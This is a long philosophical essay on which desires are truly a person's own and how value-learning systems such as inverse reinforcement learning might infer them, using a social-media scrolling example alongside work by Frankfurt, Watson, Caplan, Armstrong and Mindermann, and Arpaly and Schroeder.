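Suppose a man decided at twenty-five never to accept help from his family. Ever since, he has treated his wish for help as no reason to ask for it, and he chose his job and his flat partly on that basis. At fifty he thinks the policy was a mistake that ended his closeness to his brother, but he still turns down his brother's help.

He may regret having adopted the policy but think that, given how his life is now arranged, it is better to keep it. His policy and his judgement then agree about what to do now, and the case is no problem for Bratman's view. It becomes a problem if the man thinks he should drop the policy today but keeps following it. The policy still governs his reasoning, no rival policy opposes it, and it connects his fifties to his twenties better than almost anything else about him. But a machine that concluded from the policy that he does not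 value his brother's help would be treating what he thinks is his worst mistake as his considered view.

Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a general version of this problem by asking whether someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one. If he can, he is only acting as if the desire gave him a reason, and it is hard to see why that would make the desire his own in any important sense. If he can't, that is probably because having the policy amounts to believing that the desire gives him a reason, which is close to Watson's view.

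A policy's stability is not enough to show what an agent values. Hinchman (2017) argues in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* that people can have stable intentions without their actions being fully attributable to them, and gives the example of an unwilling addict who makes plans. Such an addict might arrange his shifts and rent around his drug supply for years. Bratman can answer that the addict plans how to get the drug without having a policy of counting his craving as a reason. That answer does not work for the man who refuses his brother, because his policy is about what to count as a reason.

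Bratman could instead appeal to the regret itself. Hinchman's earlier *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) discusses a "No-Regret" condition that Bratman uses to explain the stability of intention. Roughly, someone has good reason to stick to a plan despite temptation if he would not later regret sticking to it. The man fails this condition, but what he regrets depends largely on what he thinks good, so using the condition to deny his policy authority relies on judgement again. Combining the two accounts seems more plausible. A policy can settle how someone ranks things she considers worthwhile, as the medical student's does, but it loses its authority once she thinks that continuing to follow it is a mistake.

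### Does owning a desire give someone a reason?

Even if one of these accounts correctly identifies which desires are a person's own, it doesn't follow that she has reason to satisfy them. According to Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Jonathan Dancy holds that desiring something is never itself a reason to pursue it. Levy (2014), in *Normativity and self-relations*, criticises a similar inference that Bratman makes elsewhere, from the claim that an incoherent person fails to govern herself to the claim that she has reason to be coherent.

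Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, takes the opposite, neo-Humean view that a person's reasons rest ultimately on what she wants or cares about. He considers alien desires the most serious challenge to this view. There is a hint of the problem in ordinary speech, where people are more likely to say "I have a desire for" something when talking to a psychiatrist, and "I want" it when they would like advice on getting it.

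A neo-Humean could say that Watson's mother has a weak, outweighed reason to kill her child, though Frankfurt refused to say this of the father. Hubin defends this kind of reply for many odd desires. He compares a critic who is sure that no such reason exists to a speedboat passenger who claims to feel that no feeble propeller is pushing the other way. But he finds the reply less convincing for alien desires, because some are strong and persistent, and a theory that merely weighed them against everything else might have to recommend acting on them.

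Hubin thinks the obvious repair, letting only values give reasons, excludes too much. He might have a whim to take off his shoes and splash through the puddles while walking home in the rain from a formal occasion. He doesn't value puddle-splashing, but if he gives up little by doing it, the whim seems to give him a reason. He thinks that appealing to a value such as *joie de vivre* here would be one thought too many. He also mentions his brother-in-law, who plans to play golf in every county in Illinois. Hubin therefore uses values as a screen, so that any desire gives a reason unless it conflicts with the agent's values, in which case it gives none.

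| What gives reasons | The urge to drown the child | The whim to splash in puddles |
|---|---|---|
| All desires | A reason, which others outweigh | A reason |
| Values only | No reason | No reason |
| Values, and desires that do not conflict with them | No reason | A reason |

The screen would suit a learning system because the system could fetch someone a biscuit without first establishing that she values biscuits. In a reward function that gives each desire a weight, only the desires that conflict with her values would get zero. Hubin admits, however, that he has not worked out what counts as a conflict, or what to do when a desire conflicts with one value and serves another. The feed raises both problems. Scrolling takes time from the woman's sleep and reading, but it is not opposed to them as drowning a child is opposed to loving it. If competition for time were enough, the screen might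 exclude the puddles too, since they make Hubin late. If only outright opposition counted, the screen would allow two hours of scrolling. And because she is happy with thirty minutes, the screen would have to exclude an amount of scrolling rather than the desire itself.

### Does success in what one values make life go better?

*Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) examines a theory on which a person's life goes well largely to the extent that she succeeds in what she values. On this theory, to value something she must have a lasting attachment to it for its own sake and take that attachment to represent who she is and wants to be. She must also let it guide her feelings and decisions, and understand what the thing is really like. She must succeed through her own activity and know that she has succeeded. If she meets a sick stranger on a train and hopes he recovers, his recovery does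 not benefit her.

The requirement of activity affects what a machine can do for someone. Raibley requires only that the woman contribute to her success, not that she achieve it alone. If she sets a timer that closes the feed, she can count the reduced time on it as her own success. But if a machine reduces that time without involving her, that is not in itself a success of hers, though she may do something valuable with the time she gains.

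Raibley then raises several objections to the theory and revises it. Buying and eating an apple on impulse at a market seems to do someone a little good, even if she doesn't value it. The philosopher Daniel Haybron imagines a lawyer, Claudia, who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She has plenty of wealth and status but is stressed, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She has made no error of fact or reasoning and does not regret her choice, so the theory implies that she is doing rather well. A woman with anorexia may endorse her low weight stably and knowingly. The theory would then count refusing a meal as directly good for her to some degree, even if it is bad for her overall.

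The revised theory compares a life with a model of someone who functions well as an agent. Such a person succeeds in what she values and has the health and temperament to keep succeeding, and her values respond to experience and fit her drives and emotions. The anorexic woman's undereating damages capacities she needs for everything else she cares about. Claudia's ambitions clash with her emotional nature, and Raibley counts the clash itself as a harm. The theory now treats small desires, such as the one for the apple, much as Hubin's does, since satisfying them is good for a person if they do not clash with her values.

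These changes make the account of welfare much more believable, but they weaken the connection between welfare and identification. Claudia still values status as much as ever. A machine that served her values would help her make partner, while one that served her welfare might suggest she try teaching, which she would also find worthwhile and which would make her happier.

### Three questions about the feed

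Suppose a machine may ask the woman with the feed one question before it starts to help her. An engineer who favoured the endorsement view would have it ask what she wishes she wanted. David Lewis would need a more elaborate version of this question, because he tied values to what people would desire to desire under ideal conditions. A follower of Watson would have the machine ask what she thinks is good, and a follower of Bratman would have it ask what her rule is.

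She might say she wishes she felt no pull towards the feed. She might also think the feed is worth an hour on Sundays, when her cousins abroad post their news, and ten minutes on other nights. And her rule might be thirty minutes every night, Sundays included, because she knows that if she made one exception she would soon make others. She can hold all three sincerely and without confusion.

The answers lead a machine to behave differently when she reaches the thirty-first minute on a Sunday. A machine that learned only her wish might turn off autoplay to weaken the pull, but it could not tell when she ought to stop. A machine that learned her judgement of what is good would leave the feed open for another half hour, and one that learned her rule would close it. On a Tuesday, the machine that learned her judgement would be stricter than the one that learned her rule, and would close the feed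 after ten minutes.

Real data can also mix up these questions. The participants who set daily limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues were choosing rules. An engineer who took each limit to be the amount of use the participant thought good would misread anyone who had set a low limit because she expected to overrun it.

On Sundays the woman's rule is stricter than her judgement because she expects the desire to influence that judgement late at night, as Watson described. A machine that kept the feed open because she thinks an hour is worthwhile would make the exception she meant to rule out. But if the machine could reliably close the feed after an hour, she would have less need for a strict rule, and at breakfast it could ask her whether she wants to change the rule.

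## The case for reading values from conduct

A machine that asks the woman about her wish, her judgement or her rule has to take her word for the answer. Economists have traditionally been reluctant to do that, and prefer to work with revealed preferences, which an observer ascribes to a person based only on her choices. The woman gives up nothing by saying she wants to scroll less, whereas each extra hour on the feed takes an hour from sleep or reading, and she makes that trade most nights. An economist might say that she would go to bed if she really preferred sleep.

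Choices are also easy to measure. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, describes the standard approach in welfare economics, which assumes that people choose what they prefer and are better off when they get it. A record of people's choices then measures both their preferences and their welfare. Fanciullo suspects that this convenience is the only reason to accept the approach. People sometimes prefer to suffer a harm in someone else's place, for example, and getting what they prefer need not make them better off. This is an objection to reading welfare from choices, but the choice to take the harm is still very good evidence of what the person values.

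### Caplan on professed regret

Some economists go further and ignore what people say altogether. Bryan Caplan, also an economist, calls it "absurdly dogmatic" to dismiss words on principle when nearly everyone professes noble aims (Econlib, 2014). He would rather check the words against behaviour, as psychologists do. They have found a social desirability bias, a tendency to answer questions in ways that make a good impression. For instance, people overstate their charity and understate their drug use. Some flattering claims pass the check, and Caplan accepts that voters are largely unselfish and that managers sincerely hate firing people.

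On Econlib (2006), Caplan imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. The man gets some pity if he says he was a fool, but horrified looks if he says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so he has a reason to profess regret whether or not he feels any. On Econlib (2007), Caplan concludes that "much – perhaps most" talk of self-control problems reflects social desirability bias rather than inner conflict.

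Caplan also looks at whether people will pay for self-control. The website stickK lets users pledge money that they forfeit if they miss a goal. A smoker could agree to lose $100 for every pack he smokes and take nicotine tests to prove he had abstained. In a 2014 Econlib post on the market for self-control, Caplan reports that the site had about $17 million at stake and claimed to have prevented 2.5 million cigarettes from being smoked. That is impressive for a start-up but tiny compared with the number of people who say they want to quit something. Caplan questions how much a smoker really cares about quitting if he won't accept a weekly cheek swab.

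Caplan's most general argument is a test based on incentives. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) defends the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that mental illness is a myth. It distinguishes constraints, which limit what a person can do, from preferences. Flu is a constraint because it makes a person weaker and slower. Alcoholism, Caplan argues, is just an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things. In doubtful cases, he asks whether a strong enough incentive would change the behaviour. An alcoholic who stops drinking at gunpoint was able to stop all along, whereas a paralysed man could not walk even at gunpoint. Much weaker incentives often work too. Drug users buy less when prices rise, and many heavy users will give up drugs for a moderate payment.

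The test is good at detecting compulsion but much worse at distinguishing preference from akrasia, because someone who acts against her own judgement could also have done otherwise. The woman would certainly put down her phone at gunpoint, but this shows only that she can. An exhausted runner could probably manage another mile at gunpoint too, and nobody would conclude that she had merely preferred to stop. Caplan's later defence, *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, grants that people often wish they had different preferences, but replies that this does not turn their preferences into diseases. (*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, by Alexander, a psychiatrist, also disputes Caplan's argument.) Caplan may be right about diseases, but if the woman wishes she had different preferences, she has the conflict that he suspects people of inventing.

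Social desirability also explains public regret better than private regret. One reader of the Econlib post replied that he regrets hours of blogs and video games that nobody else knows about. Caplan concedes that talk of addiction is "partly sincere" and says he is unusually self-satisfied. Low sales at stickK don't prove that few people want help, either. When Allcott and colleagues gave people a free limit-setting tool, most chose to use it. Pledging 100 dollars is riskier, especially for someone who can't predict the month ahead.

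Still, Caplan is right that some people complain about their habits because they think they ought to, and a learner that believed every complaint would misjudge what these people value. Field experiments on social media feeds can help show how common such complaints are.

### Predicting conduct in other circumstances

A defender of revealed preference can also require more of a claim about the woman's values than that it fit her past behavior. It should also predict what she would do if she had different information or if other people behaved differently. Suppose her friends arrange their weekends through the feed. Her scrolling so far could mean that she values the feed for itself or that she values her friends. If her friends moved to a group chat, she would keep scrolling in the first case and probably follow them in the second.

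This conditional version also makes Caplan's suspicion testable. If the drunk professes regret only to win sympathy, he should stop professing it among people who think no worse of him for drinking. If he still professes regret in their company, and pours the whiskey down the sink when he is alone, Caplan's explanation becomes much less plausible.

Reading values from conduct also helps with an ambiguity in the word "preference". Fanciullo discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. Jill prefers wine in the sense that it attracts her, but she prefers water once she takes her promise into account. Fanciullo calls the first a genuine preference and the second a behavioural one. Jill's drinking water reveals only the behavioural preference, but an observer who also knew that she would have drunk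 wine without the promise could work out both.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference mathematical. The designer first describes the person's situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. For each candidate reward function, the learner calculates how someone with those rewards would behave and compares the prediction with what the person did. It then ranks the candidates by how probable each makes the observed behaviour, adjusted for how plausible each was beforehand.

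To do the calculation, the learner needs some rule that connects rewards to actions. The usual rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula to any number of actions, and makes better ones exponentially more likely:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\alpha Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $P(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $e$ is about 2.718. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect from taking that action, including the immediate reward $R(s,a)$ and any later reward. The sum in the denominator runs over every action $b$ available to her, so the probabilities add to one. The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably she picks the better action. At $\alpha=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best.

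Suppose the woman reaches the thirty-minute mark on seven evenings and keeps scrolling on six of them. Let $\Delta$ be the expected reward of continuing minus the expected reward of stopping. The odds of continuing are 6 to 1, and under the rule they equal $e^{\alpha\Delta}$, so the best-fitting value of $\alpha\Delta$ is $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. It could be that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is 1.8, or that $\alpha$ is 6 and $\Delta$ is 0.3. This uncertainty is not very serious, because she prefers continuing in both cases.

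A worse problem is that the rule treats every departure from the best action as random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over many evenings, but the woman's errors, if that is what they are, nearly all go in the same direction. As she gives in more often, the learner assigns a higher probability to the hypothesis that she likes giving in.

### Three explanations of the same scrolling

The formula fits the data exactly as well if $\alpha$ is negative. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\Delta=-1.8$, the product is again 1.8, but these values would mean that the woman hates scrolling and keeps doing it because she reliably picks whatever she likes least.

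Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is completely general. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all her rationality, bias and confusion. Her policy $\pi$ specifies what she does in every possible state. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if $p(R)=\pi$. The learner is given only $\pi$ and has to recover both $p$ and $R$, which is a bit like finding two numbers from only their product.

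Three pairs always fit, and they use a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

| Planner | Reward function | Description of the woman | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$ | Rational, and likes scrolling | Help her scroll |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$ | Perfectly anti-rational, and hates scrolling | Stop her |
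| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Has a fixed habit and no preferences at all | Nothing in particular |

These descriptions apply to her whole life as well as to her evenings. By the second, she also hates phoning her sister.

Watching her in more situations does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every state, so it could predict her perfectly and still have no reason to choose one row over another. The conditional version of revealed preference therefore fails too, unless it includes some independent standard for what makes a good model of a person. Any reward function is compatible with her policy, since some planner would turn it into her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result, which implies that a machine cannot act safely by hedging unless it makes assumptions about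 the planner. Whatever it does, under some reward function its regret, the shortfall from the best it could have done, is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It would be natural to hope that the anti-rational woman is a needlessly complicated hypothesis. To check this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces any compatible $p$ and $R$ can produce her policy with one more short step, by applying $p$ to $R$. So, for some small constant $c$,

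$$K(p,R)\ \geq\ K(\pi)-c.$$

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. All three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because a programmer could build each of them from the policy with a few extra lines of code. A preference for simplicity therefore favours them. It also cannot distinguish any sensible account of the woman from its opposite, because the programmer only has to put one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner to turn one account into the other.

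A sensible account is probably more complicated than all three, because it has to include facts about error that her behaviour doesn't contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account of those people would have to specify how much of each price was bias and how much was taste, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The woman's case needs such numbers too, and Allcott and colleagues could estimate them only by using a model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are simple but only conjecture that the sensible ones are more complex. They also admit that their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short.

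Nobody would seriously believe the second or third row. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this is because people share "normative assumptions" about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner needs some of these assumptions too, and cannot get them from observation alone, however careful.

Looking inside a person might help an observer read her values from her conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice in the last round of a poker game with Bob. She holds a full house, and he can beat it only with a very unlikely pair of cards, though he has been playing as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards in this hand, but an observer who could see whether she was calculating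 from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she had. If Alice is human, that would require knowing what her brain activity represents, which is itself a hard problem.

### Adding specific errors to the model

Researchers can also build a particular kind of error into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, motivate this with the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

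They model two sources of error, false beliefs and a way of valuing the future called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value. The constant $k$ sets how steeply value falls with delay. With $k=1$ and a step of one day, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the agent takes 100 dollars now instead. If both payments are thirty days further away, they are worth about 3.4 and 3.2, and the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. When the thirtieth day comes, the agent changes its mind.

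Some of these agents anticipate this change of mind and others do not. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small map of a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, but it goes past a doughnut shop and she ends up there instead. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

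The routes are much more informative than the meals. If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Her route suggests that she was heading for the café and then gave in to temptation. The woman may leave similar evidence if she puts her phone in another room at ten and fetches it half an hour later. A learner that recorded only her screen time would miss this.

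In one test, the model was given three trips by an agent, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café by the longer route. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model that did not allow for this kind of inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Another experiment gave clearer evidence. After first seeing the agent go to the café twice, 120 people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the later trips. Participants who had not seen those first two trips more often supposed that the agent had a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or just liked one shop better.

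With this model, unlike the standard one, we can infer that someone prefers the option she chose less often. But the inference assumes that her preferences are the ones she would have without discounting. Someone who thinks it's better to enjoy doughnuts as they come along could reasonably reject that assumption, because the three trips don't show that Alice's plan at the start is a better guide to what she values than her desire at the shop door.

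### A platform with good intentions

An incorrect assumption about error can do harm even if the machine's only goal is to help. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a model of a user who has an impulsive system and a reflective one. If an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive system, the user automatically goes on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the feed at all.

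Let $p$ be the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system, and $q$ the probability, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective system while it is interested and nothing afterwards. The time the item takes would be worth $W$ if the user spent it on something else. A session has an expected $1/(1-q)$ items that the reflective system wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ items that the user sees only because she can't get away. The expected length $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are therefore

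$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Suppose that $\bar v=1.5$ and $W=1$.

| The feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | about 14 | about 7 |
| Harder to leave | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
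| As hard to leave as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The platform observes the number of items but not the benefit. The second and third feeds both raise the session from 10 items to about 14, so the platform would rate them equally, although one gives her about seven times as much benefit as the other. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to leave, her sessions grow until the feed is worth nothing to her, and then she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform can vary only $p$, the session length that looks best to it leaves the user with no benefit.

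The platform should not necessarily make $p$ as small as possible, because content that is hard to leave may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that each rise of 0.1 in $p$ also adds 0.04 to $\bar v$. Starting from the first feed, the user's benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. As $p$ rises beyond 0.5, the platform would still see sessions lengthen, from 11 items to almost 19, when her benefit is again zero.

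The paper explicitly assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. With this assumption, the model explains how a well-meaning platform can make its users worse off. Without it, the formula for $S$ would measure only the session's value to one of the user's two systems.

### Means and ends

Even someone who makes no mistakes can mislead a learner. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees a user choose vegetables over ice cream. If the user likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If the user dislikes them but eats them for health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Similarly, the woman may go through a hundred posts on Sundays to find the four from her cousins. A machine that infers she likes scrolling would offer more posts, when she would be happier with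 just the four.

Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method of learning rewards from comparisons can make this mistake. The method assumes that people choosing between two short sequences of events compare only the rewards within the sequences. But people also consider where each sequence will leave them. The researchers prove that when people do this, a learner with unlimited comparisons between single steps learns the value of each state, which includes everything the person expects to follow from it, and treats that value as the reward. With longer sequences, it learns some mixture of the two.

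Confusing means with ends can have severe consequences. In Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, with a reward of −1, to reach a very good one. Each visit to the good state sends it back to the beginning, where it usually waits a long time. A machine that has learned to treat the unpleasant state as good in itself goes there and stays forever, which is the worst policy available. Even slight confusion is enough to cause this if the final reward is large and the wait is long. The proof covers only this small example, but they expect similar failures wherever good states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat.

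This problem differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the person here correctly judges where each choice will lead. The learner is wrong about what the person's choices depend on. Knowing that someone is rational is therefore not enough to recover what she wants for its own sake.

### Where the assumptions come from

Once a designer supplies assumptions about error, conduct can show a lot. If the designer assumes that people discount the future hyperbolically, a few trips across a map give some evidence of how steeply they discount and what they set out to get. Conduct can also count against an assumption. A designer who thinks the woman wants to stop at thirty minutes should start to doubt it if she ignores a free and convenient limit for months. The designer could always explain this by adding another bias, but at some point it becomes more reasonable to accept that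 she likes the feed.

The assumptions needed to infer values from conduct have to come from somewhere other than the conduct itself. Evans and colleagues checked their model against ordinary people's judgements about why someone ended up in a doughnut shop, and they list finding an alternative to that standard as a priority for further work. Such judgements are a sensible place to start, because people are good at explaining familiar behaviour. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that the order of the questions can change what someone says about her own values.

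When people decide whether somebody made a mistake, they also rely heavily on what that person thinks of it. Kleinberg and colleagues began by noting that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and without that regret we would have much less reason to count the reflective system's preferences as the real ones. The conduct view was meant to avoid relying on what people say about their own conduct, but a learner that follows it will probably need such statements to decide which conduct to count as a mistake. Caplan's warning applies to these statements too, since the woman may say she regrets her evenings because she thinks she is supposed to.

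## The case that unendorsed desires can be the agent's own

Caplan suspected people of professing regret to make a good impression, but people can also learn sincere regret from others. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and believes that this wrongs Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He wishes he had the strength to turn Jim in. On the endorsement view, this wish expresses Huck's values, and his loyalty to Jim is a lapse.

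Defenders of the whole-mind view hold that a person's values depend on her feelings, her habits and things she has only half noticed, as well as on the opinions she would defend. On this view, neither what she endorses nor what she did last is enough to determine what she values.

### Huck's decision

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses Huck's story to separate sympathy from moral judgement. Bennett takes sympathy to include any kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring someone misfortune. As Huck and Jim near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck decides to report him and sets off for shore in a canoe. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Then two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words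 out, and says the man is white.

Bennett notices that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Miss Watson never did Huck any harm, and Jim plans to steal his own children from a man Huck has never met. Jim's gratitude weakens Huck's resolve without leading him to think about what friends owe each other. Huck therefore has a second-order volition to do what he takes to be his duty, and on Frankfurt's early account his sympathy is as alien to him as the unwilling addict's craving. Watson's account gives much the same result, because Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in.

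According to Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck has more than an unreasoned feeling, because he responds to the fact that Jim is a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel supports neither Bennett's lessons nor Arpaly's. Clarke may be right about the novel, but the philosophical argument only requires that a boy like Arpaly's Huck be possible.

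A machine that served Huck's endorsed desires would help him reach the shore to turn Jim in. That would be terrible, but mostly because of what would happen to Jim, and it would be just as terrible if Huck were wholehearted about it. Another of Arpaly's cases, which Harman also discusses, tests the endorsement view better because nobody else gets hurt. A woman quits her doctorate in chemistry and thinks she is probably being weak-willed. She has in fact been slowly noticing that chemistry does not suit her, but she realises this only later. A machine that helped her stick to her considered judgement would have kept her in the programme.

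Instincts can be wrong too. In Harman's example, someone who knows that she is unhealthily hungry for power should be suspicious of her inclination to become head of her department. But another person might have so little self-esteem that she mistakes a reasonable ambition for a hunger for power. A learner that discarded every desire its user disowned would help the first person but harm the second.

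### Depth and integration

In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call Huck's behaviour inverse akrasia, because his weakness of will leads him to do the right thing. They think he deserves praise for it, and that theories that locate the self in one part of the mind, such as reason or higher-order volitions, cannot explain why.

On their theory, a motive represents a person to the degree that it is integrated into her whole personality. A motive is fully integrated when it is deep and does not conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. It makes no difference whether the motive comes from reason or appetite. Huck's affection for Jim fits with his broad and ready sympathy for people, while he picked up his belief in slavery in rural Missouri and never examined it. The two conflict, so neither is fully integrated, but the affection is connected to much more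 of his personality.

On this theory, endorsement still affects how far a desire is the agent's own. The woman's desire to scroll conflicts with her disapproval of it, her love of novels and her need for sleep, and together these conflicts make the desire less her own. An engineer who followed Arpaly and Schroeder would give the desire a small weight in a reward function that weights each desire, whereas Frankfurt's treatment of outlawed desires suggests a weight of zero. The two approaches hardly differ on the father's sudden urge to kill his son, because that urge conflicts with nearly all his other attitudes.

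Praise and blame require only rough comparisons of depth, but a learning system would have to measure it. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, offers a more definite test. He identifies the deep self with what a person cares about, and recognises a care by four effects. A person who cares about something is motivated to pursue it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, is disposed to judge it good, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. She might take a pill that would erase the care, but some part of her would feel a loss.

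This resembles Frankfurt's later account of caring, which Sripada quotes, but a person can pass the test without identifying with the care or even knowing about it, and can fail it while sincerely believing that she cares. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, objects that in real cases of addiction, Sripada's account wrongly makes people who are struggling to recover responsible for their relapses. This is a serious objection to a theory of blame but less damaging to a theory of what people value, since a recovering drinker may well feel that he has lost something he cared about.

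### What a strict upbringing can teach

Sripada adapts one of Watson's examples to show why judgement is not enough to reveal where a person really stands. Watson's character could recognise in a cool moment that he no longer saw any justification for his aversion to divorce. Sripada's character grew up among puritans and believes that he must avoid sexual pleasure at all costs. He would say so even in his coolest moments, because the standards he reflects with come from his upbringing. Sripada suggests that unbridled lust might do more than calm reasoning to show the man where he really stands. Nothing in him functions as a care for sexual propriety, though he may care about pleasing his family and his church.

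The same upbringing could have given him a genuine care. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone may keep kosher strictly from childhood and then realise that the rules mean nothing to her. Until then, an observer would have had trouble telling her apart from a devout woman.

Rudy-Hiller uses the distinction to argue against inferring that a desire is someone's own from the fact that they deserve praise for acting on it. Suppose Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. This goes against his deepest cares, and he acts only on a judgement he absorbed growing up in Missouri, yet he is surely to blame. Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, describes a similar case, in which a student drinks himself nearly unconscious and goes on a racist and sexist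 rant that does not reflect his stable character. His friends may accept that it does not and still be right to be angry with him. If people can deserve blame for things that are not deeply their own, they can perhaps deserve praise for such things too, so admiring Huck does not prove that the sympathy was his own.

That weakens Arpaly and Schroeder's main argument, but the examples of the puritan and the chemist do not depend on that argument, because neither example requires us to praise anyone. A harder problem is that almost any action can be described as expressing some care. A Huck who turns Jim in could be said to care about property, and the unwilling addict could be said to care about pleasure. Rudy-Hiller rejects the use of such redescriptions to rescue theories of the deep self. Without some limit on what counts as a care, a learner could attribute any care to an agent, much as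 Armstrong and Mindermann's learner could fit any reward function to any behaviour.

People also disagree about which side of a divided person is the real one, and their own moral views affect their answer. Faraci and Shoemaker's *Good Selves, True Selves* describes an experiment by the psychologist George Newman and colleagues about a man called Mark. For some participants, Mark was an evangelical Christian who thought homosexuality was wrong but felt attracted to men. For others, he was a secular humanist who thought homosexuality was perfectly acceptable but had a negative feeling about same-sex couples.

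| Participants | Mark's beliefs and feelings | Only his feelings express his true self | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Disapproves, but is attracted to men | 57% | about 30% |
| Liberals | Approves, but has negative feelings | 38% | 43% |
| Conservatives | Disapproves, but is attracted to men | about 26% | about 42% |
| Conservatives | Approves, but has negative feelings | 68% | about 20% |

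Both groups were more willing to dismiss Mark's beliefs as peripheral when they disagreed with those beliefs. Some of the confidence that Huck's kindness reflects his true self may therefore just be confidence that kindness is good. In their own studies, Faraci and Shoemaker asked about a racist who goes against his principles by helping a black stranger get up. Participants rated his praiseworthiness 5.40 out of 7 if he had learned racism growing up on an isolated island, and 4.28 if he had adopted it as an adult despite a decent upbringing. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when something outside them, such as a bad childhood, can explain what is bad in them. If an engineer asked human raters which of a user's desires were really hers, the answers would depend a good deal on the raters' own moral judgments.

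### What the endorsement theorist can reply

Bennett already gives the best reply to Huck's case, which is that Huck knows only one morality and never thinks of changing it. After tricking the slave-hunters, Huck reasons that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He concludes that there is no use in learning to do right and resolves to do whatever comes handiest from then on. It does not occur to him that nobody can own a person and that he has therefore stolen nothing.

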